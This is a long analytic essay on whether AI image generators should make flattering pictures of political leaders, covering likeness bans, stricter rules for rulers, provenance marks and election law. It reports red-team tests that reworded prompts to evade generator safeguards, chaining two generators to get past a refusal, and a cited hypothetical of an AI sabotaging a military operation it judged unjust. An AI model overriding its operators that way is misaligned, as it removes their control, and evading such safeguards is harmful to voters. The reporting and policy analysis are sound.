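This argument works only if voters know the leader wanted the picture, which is often unclear in Trump's case. Voters can still learn something from his decision to publish it. But they learn little from the fortieth picture that they didn't learn from the first, and a vain leader refused by one company will usually find other ways to show his vanity. Refusals are therefore not much of a worry, and this argument is not a strong reason to avoid them.

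### Public money and coercive power

The most serious problem with treating a head of state like any other user is that he has public resources and powers that other users lack. His staff may make the pictures on public salaries and publish them through official accounts. He also commands soldiers, and in many countries he can influence prosecutors and regulators. If a president shares a picture of himself wearing a crown, a judge who has just ruled against him might reasonably wonder what he will do next, a worry nobody would have about a teenager who made the same picture.

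The free-speech argument is also weaker for governments. The First Amendment protects people from the state, and it doesn't give the state a right to have private companies produce its messages. FIRE's comparison with the printing press fits a citizen making a picture of the president better than it fits the president's press office. Trump's personal account is harder to classify, because he uses it for both politics and government announcements.

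A defender of equal treatment could reply that legislatures, auditors and courts should police the use of public money, because they have the authority to do so and OpenAI does not. This answer is reasonable where those institutions work, but it is much less reassuring where the leader controls them, and such a leader probably has the most to gain from official glorification.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that a president and a private customer are alike, but it does not by itself show that a company should refuse the president. To be justified, a refusal would also have to prevent some harm without blocking too many teachers, satirists and ordinary supporters who want similar pictures. When the requests are plainly fictional, the risk of blocking these other users is a better argument for serving the leader than any right the leader has.

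### What American law allows

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so an American company can generally draw a president or refuse to without violating anyone's constitutional right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two disputes over state social media laws back to lower courts. According to Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, the Court nevertheless made clear that the First Amendment protects content moderation. The case concerned platforms that host other people's posts, so it doesn't settle how far the same protection covers a company whose model makes the picture.

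Laws that restrict political deepfakes have had trouble in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, with an AI imitation of her voice. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, denounced it and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers.

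On 29 August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that it had not shown why milder measures, such as fact-checking, would fail.

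AB 2839 punished realistic fakes that could harm a candidate but left "positive representations unregulated". It also let candidates publish deceptive content about themselves if they labelled it. Judge Mendez held that these distinctions discriminated by viewpoint and by speaker. A law that banned only flattering fakes would probably also discriminate by viewpoint, because it would still allow critical ones.

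Mendez had blocked AB 2655 earlier that month because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. California appealed on 19 September 2025. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), the appeal concerns AB 2655, and California has agreed not to enforce that law against online services unless the appeals court overturns the Section 230 judgment. The case page from Kohls's lawyers lists no decision, and its latest entry is that brief, from March 2026.

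Hawaii's law was broader in that it covered deceptive advertisements that risked "changing the voting behavior of voters", which could include flattering ones. Judge Shanlyn Park held it unconstitutional in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). These rulings limit what American states can require, but a company can still adopt a stricter rule.

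### Equal treatment and the five test requests

A company that treated a head of state like any other user would make the leader look more handsome in a portrait, just as it would smooth a customer's skin for a dating profile. But it would also have to allow retouching that hides an illness from voters, because it couldn't make an exception based on the leader's office.

The company would also draw him as a superhero or a crowned king, because any user may ask for the same. It would make the picture of him as Christ if it let other users appear that way. Under Jang's test, its staff would look for a risk of real harm, and their discomfort alone would not justify refusing.

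People who hold this position disagree about the invented flood rescue. Under OpenAI's rules, a private user may not pass off a fake photograph as real, so a president may not either. FIRE's principle that liability belongs to the wrongdoer suggests making the picture and holding the leader responsible for how he uses it. A generator might make the rescue picture for a private user who said it was for a film proposal, and under equal treatment a president's aide could get it by giving the same explanation.

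## The case for keeping politicians out of image generators

A company that refuses to depict politicians doesn't have to decide whether an aide's film proposal is genuine. It gives the same answer to the aide, a satirist and a foreign propagandist.

Such a ban can cover all pictures of serving politicians, whoever asks for them, or only pictures meant to help politicians win support. OpenAI enforced something close to the first kind in 2024, while Midjourney's written rules set out the second. The second kind allows satire, but it requires the company to judge what each picture is for, which the company hoped to avoid.

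### Why a company might want a ban

A company can detect a politician's name or face in a request more easily than it can judge the user's motive. A ban on politicians' likenesses would also block both flattering and mocking pictures, so the company would not have to classify a picture that is both, such as the one of Trump looming over Mark Carney.

Trump's consent would not matter either. Brazilian election law already disregards consent for some material. In 2024 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, banned campaigns from using synthetic audio or video that imitates a person in order to harm or favour a candidate, even with that person's permission. For the October 2026 general election, the court also banned posts with altered images or voices of candidates and public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, as Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves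 restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*. The ban covered even labelled AI content. These rules govern what campaigns publish, whereas an image company would apply the same idea when someone asks for the picture.

A small company has another reason to keep politicians out of its image generator, since it may have users in dozens of countries that hold elections and few employees who could tell a harmless joke from a smear in each of them.

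### The tests of March 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that studies online abuse and disinformation, tested four image generators with 40 prompts before the American presidential election. Half the prompts asked for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, such as Trump in a jail cell, and half asked for false evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation. Researchers tried each prompt as written, then reworded it to get around the safeguards. They counted a failure if either attempt produced a realistic and misleading picture.

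The generators failed in 41% of the 160 tests. Midjourney did worst, at 65%.

| Generator | Pictures of candidates | Pictures about voting | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 0% | 55% | 28% |

DreamStudio's figure for candidates reflects both its rare refusals and the obvious errors in many of its pictures. The researchers did not count pictures with such errors as convincing.

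ChatGPT Plus was the only one of the four whose written policy barred pictures of politicians, and it produced no misleading pictures of the candidates. Image Creator had no written ban but also produced none, perhaps because it ran on OpenAI's DALL·E model. OpenAI has since dropped its ban, and its new generator illustrated most of the false claims about candidates in NewsGuard's October 2026 test. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differed, but it suggests that the old ban helped prevent misleading pictures.

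The ban did little to protect elections more broadly, because a fake picture of ballots in a dumpster doesn't have to show a politician. The candidate prompts were also all unflattering, so the tests did not show how the generators would have handled a request for a heroic portrait.

### Midjourney's block on Biden and Trump

Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had been considering a block on images of Biden and Trump since at least February 2024. He told users that pictures of Trump were fun and that he made them himself, but he thought it was "probably better to just not" during the election, according to Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season*.

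By 13 March, Midjourney was blocking images of Biden and Trump. When Associated Press journalists asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands at the beach, Midjourney rejected the prompt, and a second attempt triggered an "abuse alert" (O'Brien, 2024, *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*). Days earlier, users could still make a picture of Biden eating ice cream.

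Holz told users that he did not care much about political speech and did not want to spend all his time "trying to police" it. He called the block temporary. At the time, Midjourney listed just 11 employees on its website, while its group on the chat platform Discord had more than 19 million members. In *Midjourney quiets down politics*, Nover concluded that the company simply didn't want to judge which political speech was acceptable. That reason is less noble than protecting democracy, but it is sensible for a company of that size.

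The block worked poorly. In June 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in *Fake Image Factories II* that it had tested Midjourney again and obtained misleading pictures of Biden and Trump in half of its attempts. It found that users could bypass the block easily. Holz had warned that determined fakers would turn to other tools, which they could tune to a particular person's face.

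Midjourney's current rules ban campaign pictures but not politicians' likenesses. The company still describes itself as "a small team". It limits each person to one account and, with rare exceptions, forbids automated use, which should make it harder for a leader's staff to mass-produce portraits.

### How other companies enforced their limits

In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tested three other services over a longer period. They turned news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts and sent all of them to each service every week from early August to the end of November 2024.

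StarryAI, an art-focused service, blocked nothing. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until about two weeks before the election. It then began rejecting about 64% of the prompts, including 96% of those about people on the presidential tickets, and relaxed again two weeks after the vote. Greene and colleagues found no announced policy change that would explain this.

OpenAI blocked about 17% of the prompts. When it blocked one wording of a request, it blocked a slightly different wording only a quarter of the time. It also rewrote the prompts it accepted before passing them to the image model, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name, so an aide who asked for a heroic portrait of the president would have received a picture of someone else. For example, a request for Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, campaigning across the country became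 a request for "a Caucasian male politician".

This was probably a more effective ban than the refusals, at least for users who supplied only a written prompt. It was also less honest, unless users noticed the change and understood the reason.

### Prabowo Subianto's cartoon

A month before Midjourney blocked Biden and Trump, its generator played a prominent part in Indonesia's presidential election. Prabowo Subianto, the 72-year-old defence minister, was a former special forces commander whom the military had dismissed in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he has always denied. He had run twice before as a fiery nationalist, but this time his campaign presented him as *gemoy*, slang for cute and cuddly.

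The chubby-cheeked cartoon at the centre of this campaign was made with Midjourney's technology, according to Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024). It appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers across the country. The campaign also commissioned a married couple, both artists, to make pictures of Prabowo and his running mate with Midjourney. One of them, Lusi Yulistia, acknowledged that the service limited political content but said she used it only to change the style of an original photo.

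Midjourney's terms already prohibited using its service for political campaigns, so putting a commissioned picture of a candidate on a campaign billboard was a clear violation. Neither Midjourney nor the campaign responded when Reuters asked for comment, and the cartoon was still on display six days before the vote, which Prabowo won.

Nobody could mistake this softfake for a photograph of the general. Golkar, a party that backed Prabowo, released videos that were closer to deepfakes, in which Suharto, the country's late authoritarian ruler, urged people to vote for its candidates. The party used Midjourney and Leonardo AI for his image and cloned his voice with ElevenLabs software. Golkar labeled the videos as AI-generated, but a viewer who missed the label might have taken them for old recordings.

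A rule against deception might have stopped the Suharto videos, but it would not have covered the cartoon. Midjourney's campaign rule covered both. A ban on depicting serving politicians would have stopped the cartoon but not the videos, because Suharto was no longer alive.

The cartoon may also have helped Prabowo more than a convincing fake would have. A 19-year-old shopkeeper told Reuters that she was voting for him mainly because he was *gemoy*. She is only one voter, but many young Indonesians were born after the military dismissed him, so a friendly cartoon could shape their first impression of him.

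Indonesia's Constitutional Court has accepted that flattering pictures can harm voters even when the candidate wants them. A lawyer, Gugum Ridho Putra, had complained that candidates could polish their images without limit. In January 2025 the court ruled that candidates must use original, recent photos without excessive AI editing. The court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025) explains that heavily edited photos can win voters' favour and loyalty with false information. The summary gives no test for when editing becomes excessive, and the court's reasoning about photographs doesn't settle whether an obvious cartoon should be allowed.

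The Indonesian case also weakens the argument from company size. OpenAI had banned political campaigning in January 2024 and, the same month, removed the developer of a chatbot for Dean Phillips, an American presidential candidate. In Indonesia, nine senior campaign staff told Reuters that many of their tools ran on OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI said its initial review had found "no evidence" of this. Duffy (2024), in *AI in Context*, asked whether a policy that a company can't enforce fairly is better than no policy. She noted that no digital platform had ever shown it could enforce its rules equally worldwide.

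A ban on politicians' likenesses would need fewer staff than a ban on political promotion, because checking for a face takes less local knowledge than recognising a campaign. But someone would still have to choose the right politicians to list. Midjourney's block in March 2024 covered two Americans, so it would not have helped Indonesian voters.

### Satire, journalism and teaching

A likeness ban also stops pictures that have nothing to do with propaganda. A newspaper might want an illustration of a president as a tightrope walker, and a teacher might want one that explains a veto. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a test with harmless prompts about German candidates for the European Parliament, such as one asking for a candidate giving a speech to a crowd. The organisation thought such public figures were likely to be legitimate subjects for generated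 pictures.

Satirists have the strongest complaint against blocking pictures of politicians. When Midjourney began refusing some pictures of American politicians, one user, Boucher, asked who decided which politicians satire could target and by what criteria. Midjourney had already blocked pictures of China's leader, Xi Jinping, so the worry that a company might protect the powerful was plausible.

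Defenders of a ban can reply that these users have alternatives. Newspapers have photographs, teachers can use old cartoons, and satirists mocked rulers long before image generators existed. A ban on serving politicians would also leave most historical figures available. These replies work fairly well for teaching and news but less well for satire, because many people with a good joke about the president can't draw and, unlike the president, may not be able to hire an artist.

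A company could protect most satire by allowing cartoons of politicians and refusing realistic pictures of them. Ahmed reported that in October 2026 ChatGPT consistently answered the Brennan Center's prompts about election fraud with cartoons, although it had occasionally produced realistic fakes in earlier tests. But a rule that allowed cartoons of politicians would also allow Prabowo's, so the company would be trying to stop only deception, not flattery.

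### Incumbents and challengers

A president already has official photographers, a press office and, in some countries, state television, while a challenger may have only a phone and a few volunteers. If a company bars both from its image generator, the president loses much less.

Supporters of AI in Indonesia's election similarly told Reuters that it gave legislative candidates custom campaign tools that only major contenders could otherwise afford. One consultant said he had sold his app, which wrote speeches and slogans, to 700 candidates, though Reuters could not confirm the number.

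However, the same report called Prabowo the biggest beneficiary of generative AI in that election. He was a serving minister with a 20-point lead and the implicit support of the sitting president. Every candidate could get cheap pictures, but he also had billboards, an app and an organisation of 15,000 online volunteers to spread them. Open access to image generators does not guarantee an equal contest, and it may help the front-runner most.

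The effect of a ban also depends on its wording. A ban on likenesses of serving politicians would let a challenger who holds no office make heroic pictures of herself, giving her an advantage over the president, but it would stop her from using the same tool to mock him. A ban on promotion would formally restrict both candidates but hurt the challenger more, since the president could still rely on his photographers.

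Campaigns and outside groups spent about $137 million on AI-made or AI-assisted advertisements in the 2026 American midterms, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms as Fake 'Death to America'* (2026). Well-funded groups can pay someone to run an open-weight model. Ordinary internet users generally lack the skills or hardware to adapt one, as Greene and colleagues point out, and a first-time candidate may too. The objection is therefore serious against a promotion ban, especially where the government controls the media, but much weaker against a ban that covers only people in office.

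### A ban and the five test requests

A company that bans images of politicians would refuse all five requests. Refusing the more handsome portrait would hardly hurt the leader, since any photographer could retouch it. The company would also not have to decide whether a bruise on his hand was a matter of public interest.

A company that kept politicians out of its image generator would refuse to draw the leader as a superhero or a crowned king, whether the leader or an opponent asked. These refusals are the hardest to defend, because neither picture deceives anyone and the king is an old theme of political satire. The company would also refuse to draw the leader as Christ, without having to decide what believers might find offensive.

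Under a ban on promotion, whether a generator could make a picture would depend on how the leader meant to use it. The ban might allow a retouched portrait for an embassy wall but would not allow the same portrait on a campaign poster. A superhero picture of the leader on an official account looks like promotion even between elections, though Midjourney's current rule might not cover it.

The invented flood rescue is the strongest argument for a likeness ban, because a ban would stop an aide from getting the picture by calling it a film proposal. He could still ask one generator for an anonymous man carrying a child through floodwater and ask another to add the president's face. The Brennan Center's testers used two generators in a similar way to make a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Ahmed reports that Runway, which makes image and video generators, replaced the ballots with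 ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini put the ballots back when asked.

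## The case for asking more of people who hold power

A company could let its image generator draw politicians for ordinary users but apply a stricter standard when a ruler asks for the picture. Supporters think a ruler's control over public money and coercive power can justify a different answer to the same request.

The main argument for asking more of people who hold power comes from writing about coups. A ruler who wants to seize power, or keep it after his term ends, has always needed help from many people. He needs soldiers to obey him and officials to process his orders, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, he would no longer need their help.

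Such reluctance mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers reached the chamber and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to the half-hearted soldiers and police and to the citizens who resisted.

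### What the documents on power cover

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They worry that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with personally loyal AI systems, that someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and that a small group could gain sole access to the most capable systems. They want AI developers to adopt rules against helping with coups and to check their models for secret loyalties. Their report does not discuss portraits of leaders.

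Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its language model, Claude. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed. Claude should refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether elections, courts and a free press can hold the powerful to account, and whether the power is used openly. The constitution does not mention flattering pictures of rulers either.

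OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Neither principle mentions praise of leaders. A more specific rule forbids content meant to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. It allows political content for a broad audience, such as a persuasive speech for a candidate, whichever politician the content concerns. A heroic portrait on a president's public account is also for a broad audience, so this rule gives no reason to refuse it. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not concern political content.

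Some researchers treat praise of a ruler as one of the things AI could do to help authoritarians. Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tests whether language models comply with authoritarian requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts Hall's test into 96 requests in eight categories, and gives personality cults as many requests as military coups or press censorship. A personality cult is organised public praise that presents a ruler as extraordinary and makes joining in a sign of loyalty. Both tests cover only language models, so they don't show what an image generator would do.

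Applying the argument about coups to pictures is therefore an inference, which none of the three main documents makes. It needs four steps:

1. Rulers need willing people to make their praise.
2. Those people's refusals have limited what rulers could do.
3. Image generators remove that limit.
4. The companies that make generators should therefore preserve some of it.

### Did artists ever refuse?

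Rulers have needed painters, sculptors and printers, but they could usually get enough of them through money and fear, whether or not the makers were willing. Soviet painters competed for commissions to paint Stalin. North Korea employs artists in a large state studio and lets only approved ones depict its leaders. Photography and cheap printing had also reduced the number of skilled people a ruler needed long before AI.

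Some artists refused and suffered for it. In 1931 the conductor Arturo Toscanini would not play the Fascist anthem at a concert in Bologna, and Fascists beat him outside the theatre. His refusal embarrassed Benito Mussolini abroad, but Mussolini governed Italy for another twelve years.

In the best example of a collective refusal, many Polish actors refused to appear on state radio and television for about a year after General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981. When actors who broke the boycott appeared on stage, audiences sometimes applauded so long that the actors could not speak. The boycott denied the junta familiar faces and made its isolation obvious, but the government survived it. The actors were also withholding entertainment in general, and most had not been asked to praise Jaruzelski.

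There is no well-known case of a ruler having to go without glorifying art because too many artists refused to make it. History may understate such refusals, since a painter could plead illness or a full diary and leave little record of refusing. But on the evidence available, the second step is much weaker for artists than for soldiers. A few hundred soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to move, but a ruler turned down by that many painters can hire others.

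### What generators change

Image generators reduce the number of people needed to make a leader's pictures. One married couple made pictures for Prabowo Subianto's campaign, a job that might once have taken a studio. But the couple were willing, and so are the supporters whose pictures Donald Trump reposts without having asked for them. Popular leaders have always had volunteers, so a generator removes little restraint on them. A generator matters more to an unpopular ruler whose own staff would rather not do the work.

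Research on language models suggests that AI is often a compliant assistant. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models with material based on real influence operations, in which authoritarian states try to sway public opinion in other countries. Most of the models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the result more harmful than the original claim, while others complied but toned the claim down.

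Whoever deploys a model can change its politics. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian system prompt, an instruction given to a model before the conversation starts, made 15 of 17 language models promote authoritarianism more. The study did not test pictures, but a government that runs its own image generator would presumably have at least as much control over it.

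The fourth step greatly overstates what a single company can achieve by refusing, which is hard to see from the comparison with soldiers. If a ruler needs 100 painters and the country has 150, he cannot have what he wants once 51 refuse. But if he needs only one image generator and ten are available, all ten have to refuse. A single company's refusal achieves even less when the ruler's staff can download an open-weight model.

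A company may still have a good reason to refuse a picture that the head of state could get elsewhere, because it is responsible for what it helps to do. In the same way, a printer may have a good reason to turn down a junta's posters even if another printer would make them. This reason is strongest when the picture will help a government intimidate people, and much weaker when it is a joke on social media.

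### Turning the view into criteria

A company can't simply ask whether a picture will contribute to a personality cult. Hall points out in *The Dictatorship Eval* that authoritarian requests "will rarely arrive labeled as such". An aide is more likely to ask for a cheerful poster for reading week. The company would do better to ask about facts that it can sometimes check:

- **Elections and the press.** Can voters remove the leader, and can journalists ridicule the picture? The company could rely on published ratings, such as those from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, and Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group.
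- **State money.** Is a ministry or another public body paying for the pictures, or for the staff who make them?
- **Volume.** Does the customer want one picture or hundreds of variations?
- **Schools and offices.** Will the picture hang where pupils or public employees have to look at it? Many democracies hang a plain photograph of the president in public buildings, so the concern is with heroic pictures.
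- **Penalties.** Could someone lose a job or go to prison for leaving the picture off the wall? Laws against insulting the leader matter here too. Thai courts can jail people for up to 15 years for insulting the king, so a shopkeeper there may not feel free to take down a royal portrait.

The penalties should count most, because a head teacher who must display the president's portrait or lose her job can't ignore it as she could a post online. If the company has good evidence of such penalties, it should refuse to make the pictures for display, whatever the answers to the other questions. The company should also refuse to make promotional pictures for a state that has neither real elections nor a free press. If the order comes from an elected government, state money, volume and use in schools are better reasons to limit it than to reject it.

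The company can see only the volume in its own records. It may know that an account belongs to a ministry, and it can look up a country's political situation. It will usually learn about classrooms and penalties from the customer or news reports, and often it will not know who the customer really is.

The company should apply these criteria only to government accounts and bulk orders, not to other pictures of the leader. Otherwise, an exile trying to mock the ruler who drove her out would lose access to the generator because her country is undemocratic. This narrower scope is the main advantage over a ban on politicians' likenesses, since teachers and satirists could still make pictures of presidents.

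### One request from two leaders

Suppose the press offices of two governments each ask for a painting of their leader as a giant holding back a storm. Each office wants one version for the leader's official account and 40 more for posters in state schools. One leader is an elected president, and the other heads a military junta.

| Criterion | Elected president | Junta leader |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and the press | Faces voters in two years; newspapers mock him daily | Has cancelled elections and jailed journalists |
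| State money | Press office on public salaries | Press office on public salaries |
| Volume | 41 pictures | 41 pictures |
| Schools and offices | Posters for state schools | Posters for state schools |
| Penalties | Teachers may leave the poster in its tube | Head teachers who don't display it lose their jobs |
| Answer | Make the picture for his account; decline the posters | Decline the whole order |

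The president gets his picture because voters and journalists can judge it for themselves. The generator refuses to make the posters because children have to attend school, and a government shouldn't use their classrooms to glorify the man in office. It also refuses the junta leader's request, even though his staff used the same words.

Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022, has many sincere admirers. These criteria would let an admirer with an ordinary account make heroic pictures of him, but would stop his government from ordering such pictures in bulk from a company that followed the criteria.

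Countries between these two extremes are harder to judge. An elected president may close one newspaper this year and two the next, and his country's rating may fall only slowly. Any threshold will treat two fairly similar governments differently. A company could reduce this problem by acting on specific facts, such as a postponed election, before the annual ratings reflect them, but that would give its staff more discretion.

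### Should companies judge governments?

Critics can fairly ask why an American software company should decide which governments are legitimate. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) raises the general worry that when an AI system refuses a request, the people who chose its rules may be coercing users who do not share their values. A refusal hardly coerces a head of state, who can hire a painter instead. But people in his country, including some who dislike him, may resent a foreign company judging their government.

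OpenAI's commitments support both sides. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, promises to resist the use of AI to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He also wants democratic processes, not just AI labs, to shape the key decisions about AI. Refusing a junta's requests would serve the first aim, but keeping a private list of acceptable governments would fit badly with the second. Hall adds that the labs are themselves gathering much money, talent and political influence, and could use AI to entrench their own power.

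Companies already make some of these judgements. American sanctions stop them from serving certain governments, and Midjourney chose to block pictures of Xi Jinping. Published criteria and outside ratings would be less arbitrary. The objection holds for fine distinctions, because a company has no special ability to tell a flawed democracy from a failing one, but it is much less persuasive when a general has cancelled elections and jailed reporters.

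### Partisan use

Employees who dislike a president could also use vague criteria against him. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* describes a similar hypothetical dispute in the military, in which an AI system reasonably concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president then accuses its maker of building an ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. In a better version, the company has already set clear rules with input from both parties and tested them in public.

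An image company could do something similar by publishing its criteria well before an election and testing them on past leaders from several parties. Joe Biden's White House and Donald Trump's would have to get the same answer to the same request. Because Trump won an election and American newspapers mock him freely, the criteria would allow a single picture of him in a cape, which would disappoint many of his critics. They would also justify limiting his press office if it ordered dozens in an afternoon. Even clear criteria leave room for bias, since someone has to decide what counts as a heroic picture, and that person will probably have political opinions.

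### One picture is trivial

A single flattering picture of a head of state will not cost a country its freedom, but small contributions to a slow process can still matter. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, partly explains why. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she stressed that power can become concentrated gradually as well as through a deliberate grab. A rule about volume addresses the total number of pictures rather than any single one.

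But if one picture adds almost nothing to a ruler's power, refusing to make it does almost nothing to limit that power. Hadshar was also discussing control over political and economic decisions, which flattering pictures may not increase. Image generators should therefore make single pictures in most cases and reserve refusals for large official orders and pictures meant for compulsory display.

### A stricter standard and the five test requests

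The company would retouch an elected president's portrait, but it would not remove a visible sign of illness from an official picture, even if it did so for private customers. It would make a junta leader's staff a plain portrait of the leader for a passport or press pass, but not one for compulsory display.

The elected president could also have his superhero picture. Whether the company made the picture of him as a crowned king would depend on how he treats the limits of his office. It would make the picture if he accepts his term limit and obeys the courts, and refuse if he has just postponed an election. As far as his power is concerned, it would treat the picture of him as Christ the same way. The junta leader's press office would get none of these pictures.

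The company would refuse to make a picture of the invented flood rescue for either leader. It might believe a private user who said the picture was for a film proposal, but it would ask a press office to name the production company and explain why the film needed the leader's real face.

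## The case for making the picture and marking it as AI-made

A company that asks a press office to name its film producer still has to decide whether to believe the answer. It could instead make the picture and mark it as AI-made, so that people who see it later can find out what it is. Supporters of this position think that a flattering picture is wrong only when it deceives someone, and that a leader may look as heroic as he likes provided nobody mistakes the picture for a record of a real event.

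### How the marks work

A provenance mark records that AI made a picture, either in attached data or in an invisible watermark. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT Images 2.5. The attached data follow C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed.

Suppose an aide asks for the picture of the flood rescue. The C2PA record works roughly like this:

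1. The generator makes the picture, and the company's software writes a short record of its origin, such as which tool made it and when.
2. The software calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the record. A hash is a string of characters that works like a fingerprint, because even a tiny change to the picture produces a different one.
3. The company signs the record with a secret key. Nobody else can produce that signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
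4. The software stores the signed record in the picture's file.
5. A newspaper that receives the file recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, the newspaper knows that the company issued this record for this picture and that nobody has changed either since.

The record is easy to lose, even by accident, because it is stored in the file alongside the picture. If a follower takes a screenshot of the president's post, the phone creates a new file that contains the picture but not the record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading, resizing or converting a picture can also destroy the record.

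SynthID puts its signal in the picture itself. One neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another learns to detect the changes. A screenshot copies these changes too, but heavy cropping, compression or editing can weaken the signal. A watermark also holds much less information than a C2PA record.

OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its pictures in 2024, and in May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks and a public tool for checking pictures. The watermark has already proved useful by linking fake pictures of Trump kissing a woman to OpenAI's tools.

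### What a mark can and can't prove

A positive result from OpenAI's checking tool means that someone generated the picture with OpenAI's tools or exported it from them. According to OpenAI, the result does not confirm that the picture is accurate or that its caption is fair. It also may not show how much of the picture is invented. A real photograph that an aide retouched in ChatGPT could get the same result as a generated picture of a rescue that never happened.

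The tool also doesn't identify who made the picture. This protects an exile who mocks her country's ruler, but a journalist can't use the tool to find out whether a heroic portrait came from the ruler's office or from an admirer.

Finding no AI mark on a picture proves almost nothing, since the picture may have lost its marks or come from another company's generator. A leader could therefore dismiss a real but embarrassing photograph as AI-made, and the lack of a mark would not prove him wrong. C2PA partly solves this problem, because some camera makers and news organisations use it to certify real photographs.

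A leader's office can also choose a generator that adds no marks. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures do nothing about pictures from less scrupulous sources. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually skip the marking step.

The biggest weakness is that ordinary viewers see neither mark. OpenAI adds a visible watermark if the user requests one, but an aide who wants the rescue to look real won't request it. A fact-checker might expose the picture within an hour, but most of the president's followers will never upload it to a checking tool. This position would protect them only if the generator put a visible label on realistic pictures by default.

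### Where fantasy ends and a false record begins

A company that labelled only realistic pictures would have to distinguish fantasy from a false record. Even a small edit can create a false record, as the White House's altered photograph of the arrested lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong shows. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s use of AI images pushes new boundaries, further eroding public trust* reports that Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had already posted the original.

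The picture showed a real woman's arrest, and only her tears were fake. That made it more deceptive than a picture of Trump in a cape, because viewers had good reason to treat it as evidence of how she behaved. People could easily prove it was altered only because Noem had published the original.

The White House defended the picture as a meme. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, told the Inquirer that people who spend a lot of time online would immediately recognise it as a meme. Their grandparents might not, he said, but they would ask their families about it because it looked real. Henry thus conceded that some people would not get the joke. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, replied that a government has a responsibility to provide accurate information.

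A visible label would have answered the grandparents' question without spoiling the joke much. If officials wanted everyone to know that the tears were fake, they had no strong reason to leave the label out. But a label would not have made the picture acceptable, because Levy Armstrong never agreed to it and it would still have humiliated her. So a company that relies on labels also needs a rule about consent.

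The leader has consented to a picture of himself in a flood rescue, so deception is the main problem. A drawing of him lifting a house out of the water is fantasy, but a realistic photograph of him in a wet raincoat, carrying a child, looks like evidence that he was there. The company would make the photograph only with a visible label. It would not have to investigate the aide's claim that the picture is for a film proposal, because a label does no harm to a real proposal but stops the picture from passing as a news photograph.

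An aide could crop the label or ask another generator to remove it. But a watermark might survive, and a journalist could then use it to show that AI had made the picture.

### What European law requires

Much of this position is law in the European Union. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the company that provides a generator to add machine-readable marks to its pictures. The organisation that uses the generator, which the Act calls the deployer, must tell viewers that a deepfake is AI-made, at the latest when they first see it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the deployer can't rely on the provider's invisible marks for this, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

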